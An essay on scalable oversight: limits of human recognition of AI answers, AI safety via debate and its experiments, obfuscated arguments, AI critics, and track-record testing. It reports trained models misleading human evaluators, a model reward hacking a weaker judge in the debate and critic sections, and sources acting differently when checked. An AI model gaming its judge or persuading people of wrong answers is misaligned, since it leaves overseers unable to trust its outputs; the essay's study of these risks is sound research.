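On 14 February 2026, OpenAI published its model's attempts at all ten problems in First Proof's first batch, which had no formal grading. Its researchers initially thought the attempt at the second problem was likely to be correct. Six days later, they said in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that they now believed it was wrong, after reading the organisers' commentary and other people's analysis. They still considered five of the other attempts very likely to be right. Unlike the outsiders who corrected them, the researchers had some reason to hope that the model had succeeded.

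OpenAI released 722 papers on 6 October 2026 and withdrew three of them less than 24 hours later, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The Xena Project attributes the withdrawals to a sign error, such as writing a plus instead of a minus. None of the three papers came with Lean code, so Lean's proof checker had not checked the faulty step.

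Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted another 14 proofs that had needed repairs by 10 October, which they consider normal for research mathematics. Together with the three withdrawals, that means people had found errors in about 2% of the papers after four days. The true rate could be considerably higher, because readers start with the most important results and a mistake in an obscure paper may go unnoticed for years. Voevodsky's mistake went unnoticed for years even though his paper was well known.

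A sign error is also among the easiest mistakes to recognise once somebody points it out, but it is hard to notice one wrong symbol among thousands of right ones. In this respect the withdrawn papers resemble the answers in ChatGPT's training data that raters had called flawless until another model showed them the mistakes.

### Is it lack of time or lack of knowledge?

None of these studies gave the same judges steadily harder questions, so they don't show exactly how recognition declines as difficulty increases. In GPQA, people inside the field scored 65% and people outside it scored 34%, but the decline between those two points could be gradual or sudden.

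For a single question, the drop in accuracy is probably sudden. A reader can reject the faulty solution about random processes only if they know the difference between "everywhere" and "almost everywhere". But different questions require different knowledge. As questions get harder, a judge will more often lack the knowledge they need, so their average accuracy should fall gradually.

A judge who knows nothing relevant should still do about as well as guessing, as long as the wrong answers are no more appealing than the right ones. Wen and colleagues showed that training can make wrong answers more appealing, and a judge facing such answers could do worse than chance.

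Lack of time explains some of these failures much better than others. The reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam could stop after five minutes, and Wen's evaluators had at most ten, so many of their mistakes were probably due to haste, though nobody tested how many they would have avoided with more time. The non-experts in GPQA could use the web and take as long as they liked, yet they did only slightly better than guessing. They might have needed months of study rather than another hour. Medical reviewers had the knowledge and the time, and may have lacked only the motivation to look for every error. When First Proof gave specialists two days with nothing else to do, they found serious faults in more than half the solutions.

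These are practical limits of individuals or small groups. On nearly all of these questions, somebody else could tell the right answer from the wrong ones, which is how the researchers knew that the judges had failed. Nobody could mark a question beyond every expert, so researchers have to use non-experts as stand-ins for humanity and test which kinds of help bring their judgements closer to the experts'. Experiments in which AI systems debate in front of a human judge work this way.

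## Can arguments between AI systems make people better judges?

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this as a way to train AI systems on questions that people cannot judge unaided. Each system states an answer, then they take turns making short statements. A person decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. Irving and colleagues hoped that honesty would then be the best strategy. Their central claim is that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

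Suppose a judge wants to know whether a 400-page report on a drug trial shows that the drug saves lives, but has time to read only a few lines. One debater, Alice, says it does, because 40 of 1,000 patients died on the drug and 60 of 1,000 on the placebo. The other, Bob, says the 40 leaves out patients who died after they stopped taking the drug. Alice replies that the count includes everyone who started the trial. Bob then quotes a footnote on page 212, which says the count excludes these deaths. A search confirms the footnote is there, and the judge rules for Bob.

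A debate can begin with a claim about 400 pages and end with a dispute over one sentence. Irving and colleagues compare a debate to a single path through a huge tree of possible arguments. The full reason for an answer may be the whole tree, but one path is good evidence about the rest if each debater always attacks the other's weakest point. Under their rules, a debater can win by exposing one flaw.

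The method is easiest to follow in arithmetic. Suppose Alice claims that there are 19 prime numbers from 1 to 64, when there are really 18. She has to split her count between the two halves of the range. The two numbers must add up to 19, so at least one of them is wrong, and Bob points to it. They then do the same with that half:

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
| --- | --- | --- |
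| 1 to 64 | 19 | 18 |
| 33 to 64 | 8 | 7 |
| 49 to 64 | 4 | 3 |
| 49 to 56 | 2 | 1 |
| 49 to 52 | 1 | 0 |
| 49 to 50 | 1 | 0 |
| 49 | 1 | 0 |

The judge only has to check some additions and notice that 49 is 7 × 7. If the range contained about 1.1 trillion numbers, the debaters would reach a single number after halving it 40 times.

### What the theorem assumes

Irving and colleagues proved that debate can in principle settle any question in PSPACE, the same large class that Shamir's interactive proofs cover. In the theorem the judge is a fast program, H, which outputs 1 when it rules for Alice. Her claim q is true exactly when

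∃x₁ ∀y₁ ∃x₂ ∀y₂ … H(q, x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …) = 1

In words, Alice can choose an opening statement x₁, and then an answer to each of Bob's replies, so that H rules for her whatever Bob says. If Alice makes one statement and Bob makes none, her statement is a certificate, and the method covers only NP. It covers all of PSPACE if the number of statements can grow as a fixed power of the question's length.

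In a debate, the opponent searches for errors, so the judge doesn't have to ask random questions as Shamir's verifier does. The judge may not need to check much of the debate either. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that the number of steps to check need only grow with the logarithm of the question's length, so doubling the length adds a fixed amount of checking.

The theorem depends on four assumptions:

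1. The question has an exact answer, and the judge has exact rules for deciding who won.
2. The judge applies those rules without error or bias.
3. Both debaters play perfectly, however much computing power that takes.
4. One debater's gain is always the other's loss, so they have no reason to cooperate.

Irving and colleagues therefore treat the theorem as an analogy and call for experiments. In their own first experiment, the judge was a program that had learned to recognise handwritten digits from six randomly chosen pixels, and it got 59.4% right. Two debaters who could see the whole image then took turns choosing the six pixels. One argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong digit it had named in advance. The judge sided with the honest debater on 88.9% of the images.

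### Judges who cannot see the text

To test debate on people, researchers need judges who know less than the debaters, and the simplest way to arrange this is to hide information from the judges. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, recruited 19 people, including 12 members of New York University's debate team, to argue and judge questions about science fiction stories. The two debaters had read the story, and each defended one of two possible answers. The judge saw only their arguments and short verified quotations from the story. For comparison, some judges questioned a single adviser, who had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

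Judges chose the correct answer in 84% of 154 debates and in 74% of 96 sessions with a single adviser, where guessing would have scored 50%. The debates were about a third shorter than the single-adviser sessions. Advisers who defended the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the single-adviser sessions that judges got wrong, they had failed to get the key evidence from the adviser, which an opponent would have had a strong reason to supply. In the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had often missed useful evidence (46%) or the judge had overlooked a clear argument (38%).

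The advantage disappeared when GPT-4 did the arguing, with judges scoring 78% in debates and 80% with an adviser. GPT-4 often repeated its quotations and was bad at defending wrong answers. A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues got much better results from a newer version of GPT-4 in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). They had it write 16 drafts of each argument and used the most persuasive one. People who could not read the stories scored 60% unaided, 78% with one adviser and 88% with a debate. In tests with AI judges, more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, while more persuasive advisers made them less accurate.

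Both experiments depended on software that confirmed whether a quotation was genuine. Khan and colleagues admit that without it, a dishonest debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer was right. The judges also lacked only information. Most could presumably have answered the questions by reading the stories, so debate saved them reading but did not have to help them judge anything they could not understand.

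### When nothing is hidden

A superhuman system might reason better than its judge from the same facts. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, looked at this kind of gap, using weaker language models in place of human judges on nine sets of questions. Debate beat a single adviser on all of them. It did less well against a judge that simply answered the question alone:

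| Type of question | Debate compared with the judge answering alone |
| --- | --- |
| Reading, with the text hidden from the judge | Better for all but the weakest judge, though letting the judge read the text worked better still |
| Mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge | Better for one judge, no clear difference for another, worse for the weakest judge and for one as strong as the debaters |
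| Questions with images | No clear difference |

The single adviser is a weak baseline for debate, because the researchers make it defend the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the adviser defended the answer it would have chosen itself, which was right for 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type. In those cases, the judge found the adviser equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. In a debate, the judge noticed wrong answers much more often, but also rejected more right ones. Most people who use a chatbot are deciding whether to accept one model's answer, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that this puts them in the position of a judge with a single adviser.

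Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested people on topics that few know much about, such as mirror life (organisms made from mirror-image versions of ordinary biological molecules). Each participant chose between a true and a false statement, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. They made sure that about half the participants started with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, but fell from 51% to 49% with a single adviser.

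That gain overstates what the judges learned. Judges who guessed at random after the debate would also have risen from 41% to about 50%, so only the last 8 points suggest that the arguments helped them find the truth. Pooling several judges' votes, with more weight given to confident judges, helped more and raised accuracy from 46% to 65%. Letting judges discuss the debate added nothing.

Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though the drop may be due to chance. People with strong opinions are another hard case. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested believers and sceptics on COVID-19 and climate change, and Carro and colleagues note that the human judges in that study gained less than their own.

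### Flaws that nobody can find

These experiments were mostly about the judge, but debaters have limits too. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano tried out debates between people and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this an obfuscated argument and had no solution to it.

Factoring gives an example. Let N be the product of two 1000-digit primes that nobody knows. Alice claims that no number from 2 up to the square root of N divides it. She cuts that range into 1,000 equal parts and states, for each part, that it contains no divisor. Exactly one of her statements is false, because the smaller prime must lie in one of the parts. Bob can know that Alice is wrong, because a quick test can show that N is not prime without revealing its factors. But he would have to factor N to identify the false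 statement. If he guesses, he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. If he guesses wrong, the debate continues with a true statement, and Alice wins.

The judge could run the quick test too, but most long arguments have no such test. The judge also can't reject an argument just because Bob says it has a hidden flaw. If N were prime, all 1,000 statements would be true, and a dishonest Bob could still make the same complaint.

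This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a debater with unlimited computing power could factor N, though real debaters can't. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes debates in which the honest side can win with limited computing power, but that still leaves the problem of arguments whose parts neither debater can work out. In 2025, UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* listed good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things debate would need to work as a safety method.

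### Estimating instead of pointing

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras offered a partial solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). Bob no longer has to find the false statement, and instead says how likely each statement is to be true. In outline, the protocol works like this:

1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each smaller claim is true.
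3. Alice picks one of his estimates and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that smaller claim until they reach one that the judge can check. Both receive rewards in every round.

In the factoring example, Bob can give each of the 1,000 statements a probability of 99.9%. His estimates imply that about one statement is false, so he doesn't have to accept Alice's conclusion. To beat him, she has to find one of his estimates that is clearly wrong, but she doesn't know where the divisor is either.

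According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), this lets honest debaters win with about as much computing power as dishonest ones, but only under assumptions about stability. Roughly, an argument is stable if small errors in the probabilities of its parts cause only a small error in the probability of its conclusion. An argument that rests on the average of 1,000 estimates is stable, because if every estimate is off by 0.1 percentage points, the average is off by at most that much. Alice's argument about divisors isn't stable, because it depends on all 1,000 statements being true. If each has an independent 99.9% chance of being true, the chance that they all are is only about 37%.

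An honest prover can therefore lose. If N were prime, Bob could still give each statement 99.9%, and Alice could show only that he was off by a tenth of a percentage point each time. Long mathematical proofs have the same weakness, because a single wrong step can invalidate one. A proof checker suits them better because it goes through every step. An honest debater might find a more stable argument for the same conclusion, but it is unclear how often one exists.

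### AI critics

In a simpler arrangement than debate, one system proposes an answer and another criticises it. OpenAI used such a critic to check ChatGPT training data. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites earlier studies in which such critics helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code, but also reported problems that did not exist.

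These false alarms matter less if the reviewer can check the critic's objections. Suppose 10 of 100 answers are wrong, and a critic objects to 8 of those and to 18 of the 90 right ones. A reviewer who can check the objections finds 8 of the 10 errors by going through 26 answers instead of all 100. Otherwise, the reviewer must either ignore the critic or throw out 18 right answers along with the 8 wrong ones.

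Elasky and colleagues found a similar difference between AI judges on programming problems and visual puzzles. In three of five pairings of a weaker judge with a stronger model, adding a critic cut the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the judge rejected about as many right answers as before. In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked much less itself once it had a criticism to read. A single criticism worked about as well as a longer exchange with rebuttals. The most useful criticisms gave the judge something to test, such as an input that made a program fail.

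Critics can also help during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a model to solve mathematics problems while a weaker model judged whether each solution was right. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its scores rose while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when it was trained with an answer key.

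The critic also needed restrictions, because in early runs it won almost every time by writing long criticisms, which the judge favoured. The researchers fixed this by penalising criticisms over a word limit, which worked for limits of up to 150 words. They think that without such restrictions, training by debate will probably teach models to exploit the judge. Their judge was a program, but in Wen and colleagues' study, a trained model misled human evaluators in a similar way.

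### Does the ceiling move?

Debate and criticism can clearly raise a practical ceiling. A judge with no time to read 400 pages can read the one footnote an AI points out, and a judge who would never have found a bug can run the input an AI says will trigger it. The judge hardly has to trust the AI in these cases, because the judge can check the evidence directly.

But the judge also has to draw conclusions from what the debaters leave out. In the drug trial, ruling for Bob makes sense only if Alice would have quoted a better sentence had there been one. The judge is trusting competition between the debaters to bring out the best evidence, which is safer than trusting either debater alone. This fails if both have the same blind spot, which seems likely when they are copies of one model. Experiments that assign one debater the right answer can't measure this risk, because they guarantee that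 someone argues for it.

The judge's capability also matters. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), more capable AI judges did better at judging debates about common misconceptions, while the debaters' success stayed constant. Khan and colleagues found that stronger debaters helped, but their judges relied on the debaters to show them a hidden text. Better debaters can give a judge more evidence, but the judge still has to be able to weigh it.

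Irving and colleagues consider a harder case, a proof that runs to thousands of pages, in a field of mathematics the judge has never studied. The debaters might narrow their dispute to one inference about "functors" and "left adjoints". Someone who has never heard of either can still see that if every functor of some kind has exactly one left adjoint, then a particular functor of that kind has exactly one. The judge would recognise a correct step without understanding what it was about, much as Lean's kernel checks proofs. Irving and colleagues expect this example to leave readers uneasy, and say that only experiments can show whether people are good at judging such steps.

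Debates about informal questions may never narrow to a step that a judge can check. Two systems debating the best economic policy for the next thirty years might get as far as disagreeing about exports in the twentieth year, and no source could settle that. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater who shows that a question can't be settled, so an honest debater might win this debate by showing that. A judge who wanted an answer anyway would have to choose which system to believe, perhaps by looking at how often each had been right before.

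## What can tests and track records settle when the reasoning cannot be followed?

People can sometimes recognise a correct answer by testing it, without following the reasoning behind it. The safest way is to test every answer. Doboszewski and Elder describe a program that searched images from the Hubble Space Telescope for asteroid trails. Nobody could follow how it classified an image. It flagged 2,487 possible new trails, and astronomers checked them and confirmed 1,701. The other 786 did little harm because the astronomers checked the results before relying on them. A track record matters when people can test only some of a source's answers and have to decide whether to rely on the rest.

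### Predicted protein structures

AlphaFold, a program from DeepMind, has the best-documented record of this kind. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding one shape by experiment can take months or years, while AlphaFold predicts it from the amino acid sequence in minutes or hours. Randolph reports in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that AlphaFold has made more than 200 million predictions, far more than experimenters could ever check.

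Every two years since 1994, a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) has tested programs like this on structures that experimenters have not yet published. The organisers release only the sequences, research groups submit their predictions, and independent assessors compare these with the experimental results. Before CASP, researchers usually tested their methods on published structures. *Assessment of Pharmaceutical Protein–Ligand Pose and Affinity Predictions in CASP16* points out that even careful researchers then risk biasing their predictions towards an answer they already know.

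In 2020 the median score for the best prediction of each single protein passed 90 out of 100, thanks to AlphaFold 2, and it has barely risen since. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, think scores have levelled off because most predictions already match the experimental structures to within experimental uncertainty. In 2024 one assessor used predictions to suggest improvements to three of the experimental structures. When a source is this accurate, a disagreement between it and an experiment no longer shows which of the two is wrong.

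AlphaFold gives each part of a structure a confidence score out of 100, which people can also test. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, laid predictions over experimental structures and measured how far apart matching points on the chain were. They measured in ångströms (Å), or ten-billionths of a metre. Neighbouring carbon atoms in a protein are about 1.5 Å apart.

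| Confidence score | Median error | Share of points off by more than 2 Å |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |

AlphaFold's confidence scores separate better predictions from worse ones, but one point in ten is badly off even where the score is very high. Only 36% of the amino acids in human proteins score that high. By comparison, two experimental structures of the same protein in different crystals typically differ by 0.3 Å. Terwilliger and colleagues recommend using the predictions as hypotheses and confirming important details by experiment.

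Not every AI system can judge its own answers this well. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tested general-purpose coding agents on predicting protein structures. The agents did reasonably well when they could search databases, but were barely better than chance at choosing between their own attempts.

AlphaFold's record is also much weaker outside single proteins. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that even the leading groups in the 2024 contest predicted only slightly more than half of the protein complexes to high accuracy. Predictions for RNA were nearly all poor unless researchers already knew a similar structure. Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, report that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories of the 2026 contest. Those rankings show which methods did best but not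 how accurate they were. CASP also deliberately made the contest harder by asking experimenters for structures that AlphaFold 3 struggles with, so the new scores will probably understate how well the programs do on ordinary proteins.

### A drug that works for disputed reasons

Doctors have prescribed metformin, the diabetes drug mentioned earlier, for decades based on its results, without an agreed explanation of how it works. More than 150 million people a year take it, according to *Controversial effects of metformin on human physiology and pathophysiology*. Before the 1990s, researchers thought it mainly made tissues such as the gut use more sugar. Later studies suggested that it mainly made the liver produce less of it.

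*Metformin inhibits mitochondrial complex I in intestinal epithelium to promote glycaemic control* (Sebo, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2026) revives the idea that metformin works mainly in the gut. The researchers gave mice a yeast gene that lets the cells lining the gut bypass complex I, the part of the cell's energy machinery that the researchers think metformin blocks. Metformin made the gut take up more sugar in ordinary mice but not in the modified mice.

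The evidence that metformin helps patients does not depend on who is right about this. The UK Prospective Diabetes Study, which began in 1977 and treated some patients for up to 20 years, randomly assigned 342 obese patients to metformin and 411 to diet alone. Random assignment leaves only chance differences between the groups, so a large difference in outcomes is probably due to the treatment. The review *Metformin* reports that the risk of death was 36% lower with metformin, with a 95% confidence interval from 9% to 55%.

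The trial measured an average effect in patients of a certain kind taking the drug in a certain way. An explanation of how the drug works would help doctors predict its effect in other circumstances. For example, if metformin works mainly in the gut, a version that bypassed the gut might do much less for patients, and doctors could not have predicted that from the trial's results.

Tests like this are slow even when AI finds the drug quickly. Insilico Medicine used AI to develop rentosertib, a treatment for a disease that scars the lungs. In an early trial, 71 patients received the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. The results were promising, but a trial that small and short cannot show whether patients live longer. A much larger Phase 3 trial, the last stage before approval, began dosing patients in September 2026. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes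 well.

Much of the difficulty of testing a drug comes from the number of patients needed. Suppose 10% of patients die on the standard treatment and 8% die on a new drug. Researchers would need about 3,200 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the new drug reduced deaths only to 9%, they would need about 13,500 in each group. If an AI system proposed a thousand such drugs, testing them all would take millions of volunteers.

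### What 300 correct answers show

Suppose a source gets a fraction p of its answers wrong, and someone checks n of them, chosen at random. The chance that all n are right is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest error rate that is still plausible after a perfect result, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so p ≈ 3/n. If all 300 answers are right, the error rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. The earlier example of a firm that checks 300 figures from a million PDF files relies on this calculation. One mistake among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%, and two would raise it to about 2.1%.

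"95% confidence" here means that a source with an error rate of 1% or more would pass the test at most about 5% of the time. A source that passes does not necessarily have a 95% chance of having an error rate below 1%. Suppose a company tests 100 AI systems, of which 10 are never wrong and 90 are wrong 1% of the time. All 10 perfect systems pass, and four or five of the others pass by luck, so nearly a third of the systems that pass are wrong 1% of the time.

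Stronger guarantees require far more tests. Showing that the error rate is below one in a thousand takes 3,000 correct answers in a row, and showing that it is below one in a million takes 3 million.

### From checked answers to unchecked ones

The rule applies only to answers that the checker could have picked. Suppose a source gives 10,000 answers and people have no way to check 1,000 of them. Even if a sample from the other 9,000 contains no errors, all 1,000 could still be wrong, which would make the overall error rate at least 10%. An honest checker would draw the 300 answers from all 10,000 and report the uncheckable ones, about 30, as unknown.

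Answers that people can check may also be easier to get right. Many of the low-confidence regions in AlphaFold's predictions are probably parts of proteins with no fixed shape, and experiments often can't show those parts either. Programs like AlphaFold have therefore been tested mostly on proteins with a fixed shape.

Doboszewski and Elder give an example from cosmology. Researchers trained a program on simulated galaxies, and it learned to use a single galaxy to estimate the density of matter in a whole simulated universe to within about 10%. But it failed on galaxies from a different set of simulations. The researchers discovered this only because they had a second set with known answers, whereas astronomers have only one real universe to test it on.

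Doboszewski and Elder would therefore test an opaque method on familiar problems before using it on new ones, and they would require an independent check in both cases. But if an AI system is the only source that can answer a question, no such check exists.

A track record also applies only to the version that was tested, and AI companies often replace their models within months. A new model can be better on average but worse at the questions a particular user asks. Repeating the old 300 checks may not reveal this, because the developers may have trained the new model on those questions. The user therefore needs new ones.

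A source may also behave differently when it doesn't expect to be checked. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in millions of its diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. The cars' excellent laboratory results were therefore almost no guide to their emissions on the road.

Surprise checks solve part of this problem. If a source has to commit to all its answers before anyone chooses which to check, it can't behave well only on the ones that will be checked. But this fails if the source can tell which answers people are able to check. An AI system asked to multiply two numbers and to recommend a thirty-year economic policy could easily predict that someone will check the multiplication.

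### When results come too late, or never

A slow test can produce a result that is already out of date. The British diabetes trial compared metformin with what was ordinary treatment when the trial began, in which doctors aimed for much higher blood sugar levels than they do now. The review *Metformin* describes that standard of care as outdated.

Economic policies are harder still to test. If thirty countries each followed an AI system's advice for thirty years and all did well, the 3/n rule would put the failure rate below about 10%, but only if their results were independent. Countries that trade with one another tend to prosper and suffer together. A single country that follows the advice once also has no control group like the 411 patients on diet alone in the British trial.

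Confirming that a disaster is rare can take too many trials to be practical. To show with 95% confidence that a type of nuclear reactor has a serious accident less than once in 10,000 years of operation, its operators would need to run reactors of that type for a combined total of about 30,000 years without one. Even with 400 identical reactors, that would take 75 years.

Engineers get around this by testing parts. If an accident requires two safety systems to fail together, and each fails less than once in 100 trials, the chance that both fail is below one in 10,000, provided the failures are independent. A few hundred tests of each system are enough to support the one-in-100 figures. But the engineers have to understand how the reactor works to know that these are the right parts to test and that one flood won't disable both. Someone who can't follow an AI system's design can't use this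 method to test it.

A test can give quick results but measure the wrong thing. Insulin and another group of drugs also lowered blood sugar in the British trial, yet patients on metformin had lower rates of death and stroke. A shorter trial that measured only blood sugar would have missed this advantage. Whether a prediction passes a test also depends on how much error the test allows. Researchers who predict how a drug molecule sits in a protein usually count an error of up to 2.5 Å as a success. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think 1 Å is more realistic for chemists deciding which compound to make next. Only about half of AlphaFold 3's predictions in the 2024 contest met that standard.

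### Why people trust chess programs

When a chess engine makes a move that grandmasters can't explain, people trust the move "because the engine wins, not because we understand it" (Jeannot, 2026, *The Industrialization of Research*).

The chess engine's record includes hard questions, so we don't have to infer from its success on easy ones that it can be trusted on hard ones. Its games keep reaching positions that no grandmaster can judge, and an engine that usually chose bad moves in them would lose.

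However, winning is evidence about a whole game, which may include bad moves that the opponent failed to exploit. To test one disputed move, people can have engines play 1,000 varied games after that move and another 1,000 after the alternative. If the first move scores 56% and the second 50%, the difference is probably real, because luck would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. This shows which move works better between engines, though not which is better against perfect play.

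Few other subjects offer tests like these. A chess game ends within hours, everybody agrees who won, and losing a test game does almost no harm. Carter adds that a stronger engine can't change how the pieces move, whereas a powerful scientific AI could change the concepts people use to describe the world, perhaps including those they would use to judge its success.

Even in a game with fixed rules, a good record can be a poor guide to unusual situations. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur Go player, won 14 of 15 games against a program that normally beats professionals. He slowly surrounded a group of his opponent's stones while making diversionary moves elsewhere, a strategy that another computer program had discovered. Thousands of wins against strong opponents hadn't revealed this weakness because strong opponents don't normally play that way, but the result was obvious to everyone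 once somebody did.

Outside games, success on easy questions supports trust on hard ones mainly when the hard ones need more of the same steps. A calculator that always adds ten-digit numbers correctly will probably manage twelve digits, if they fit on its display. But a harder question may need a different kind of step, and people who can't follow the reasoning have trouble telling whether it does. Programs that predict protein structures have had difficulty with both large proteins and unfamiliar combinations of molecules. In the 2024 contest, even the best predictions scored below 90 for 21 proteins or parts of proteins, and all but three of these came from proteins at least 500 amino acids long. Kryshtafovych and colleagues also cite a study of how drug-like molecules bind to proteins, in which accuracy fell dramatically for combinations unlike any in the programs' training data.

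A better test uses questions that nobody can answer yet but that somebody will answer soon, as CASP does. Mathematicians could do the same with open conjectures, by asking an AI system how likely each one is to be true and scoring its estimates as proofs and counterexamples arrive. But the conjectures settled first would probably be the easier ones, so the system's record might still overstate how reliable it is on the rest.

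## Does a limit on recognition bound what AI can usefully tell us?

The argument that a recognition ceiling would limit AI's usefulness rests on the premise that an answer is useful to people only if they can tell it from a wrong one. A small model shows when this holds. Suppose a share b of an AI system's answers is right, and people accept right answers with probability t and wrong ones with probability f. The probability that an accepted answer is right is then

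bt / (bt + (1 − b)f)

| Case | b | t | f | Share of answers accepted | Chance that an accepted answer is right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unreliable source, fairly good judges | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 60% | 75% |
| Reliable source, judges who cannot tell | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 90% | 95% |
| Unreliable source that has learned to persuade | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 90% | 50% |

In the first case, judging raises the share of right answers, because the judges accept right answers three times as often as wrong ones. In the second, it leaves that share unchanged, because t and f are equal and cancel out of the formula, leaving b. So 95% of the accepted answers are right only because 95% of all the answers are. The second case is a counterexample to the premise, since people can use a source like that without being able to judge any single answer.

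In the third case, the system's wrong answers appeal to people as much as its right ones. Training moved Wen and colleagues' small models roughly in this direction. People accept far more answers than in the first case, but the ones they accept are right less often. So if users approve more answers, that is no evidence that the answers are getting better.

An accepted answer can be worth acting on even if it isn't certain. If acting on a right answer gains G and acting on a wrong one loses L, acting is worthwhile on average when the odds that the answer is right exceed L/G. A 75% chance of being right justifies risking a loss of up to three times the gain, and a 95% chance justifies up to 19 times. Even an answer with a 50% chance of being right is useful to someone who would otherwise choose blindly among ten options.

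### Knowing how reliable the source is

The reliable source is useful only if people know it is reliable. In the second and third cases, people accept 90% of the answers, so they cannot tell from their own reactions whether a source is right 95% of the time or half the time. They need separate evidence, such as a random sample of checked answers. By the 3/n rule, 60 correct answers in a row would put the error rate below about 5% with 95% confidence, but somebody has to be able to recognise those 60 answers as correct.

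A weaker premise therefore still holds. To rely on an answer, people must be able to tell it from a wrong one or have good reason to think its source is usually right on similar questions. Being unable to judge one answer is no great obstacle if people can judge others of the same kind. The problem is much more serious when they can't judge any answer of that kind, because then nobody can measure b, and people have to assume that the source's record on other questions applies to these.

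*Automation Without Understanding* (Park 2026) warns that institutions will slide into this position gradually. A system that advises on military logistics or financial risk may be right often enough that people depend on it, even though they cannot examine its reasoning. Park calls this "a dangerous bargain". The model supports the worry in one respect, because people who stop checking after b was high last year will not notice when it falls.

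### Research that nobody can test in advance

The most disputed case is alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what people want. An obvious idea is to have AI do much of this research, but some alignment proposals concern systems more capable than any that exist. The decisive test of such a proposal may come only once the system is running, when a failure could be irreversible. Nobody can check how many of a random sample of these proposals worked.

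Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that people cannot get good answers to such questions by training AI on their approval. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The mistakes that human raters make are not random. They are "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors".
2. A system that learns exactly what raters approve of therefore learns their mistakes too, and it can score highest with answers that exploit them.
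3. People cannot correct for this by inspecting the answers. A more capable system considers options that they would not think of, and its plans take effect in a world that they only partly understand.
4. So if people cannot tell good proposals from bad ones, training on their approval will not produce good ones.

Yudkowsky later proposed a thought experiment in a comment on the post *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*. He imagines that in 2020 the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy wanted an AI system that would say honestly whether the foundation's view of when powerful AI would arrive was groundless. The foundation may train the system only on its own material and its judges' verdicts. When the foundation holds essay contests for criticism, the judges always give the prize to someone reassuring. Yudkowsky asks how those verdicts could produce a system with better views than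 the judges'. He says his own institute would face the same problem. Other commenters objected that he had misdescribed the foundation's forecast, which was a wide range of dates, but the thought experiment works with any mistaken view.

The argument depends on the claim that raters' mistakes are systematic. If raters got 20% of their verdicts wrong at random, the simplest rule that fitted their verdicts could still be the right one, and a capable learner might become more accurate than the raters. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI found something like this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2, using a method that encouraged GPT-4 to favour its own answers when they differed from the weaker model's. On language tasks, GPT-4 came close to the level of GPT-3.5, far above the weaker model.

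This is good evidence that the quality of the verdicts does not strictly limit the quality of the answers. But Burns and colleagues got much weaker results when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, and they warned that future systems may find human mistakes especially easy to imitate because they learn from so much human text. The essay judges in Yudkowsky's example all make the same mistake, and a shared mistake is the kind a learner has most reason to copy.

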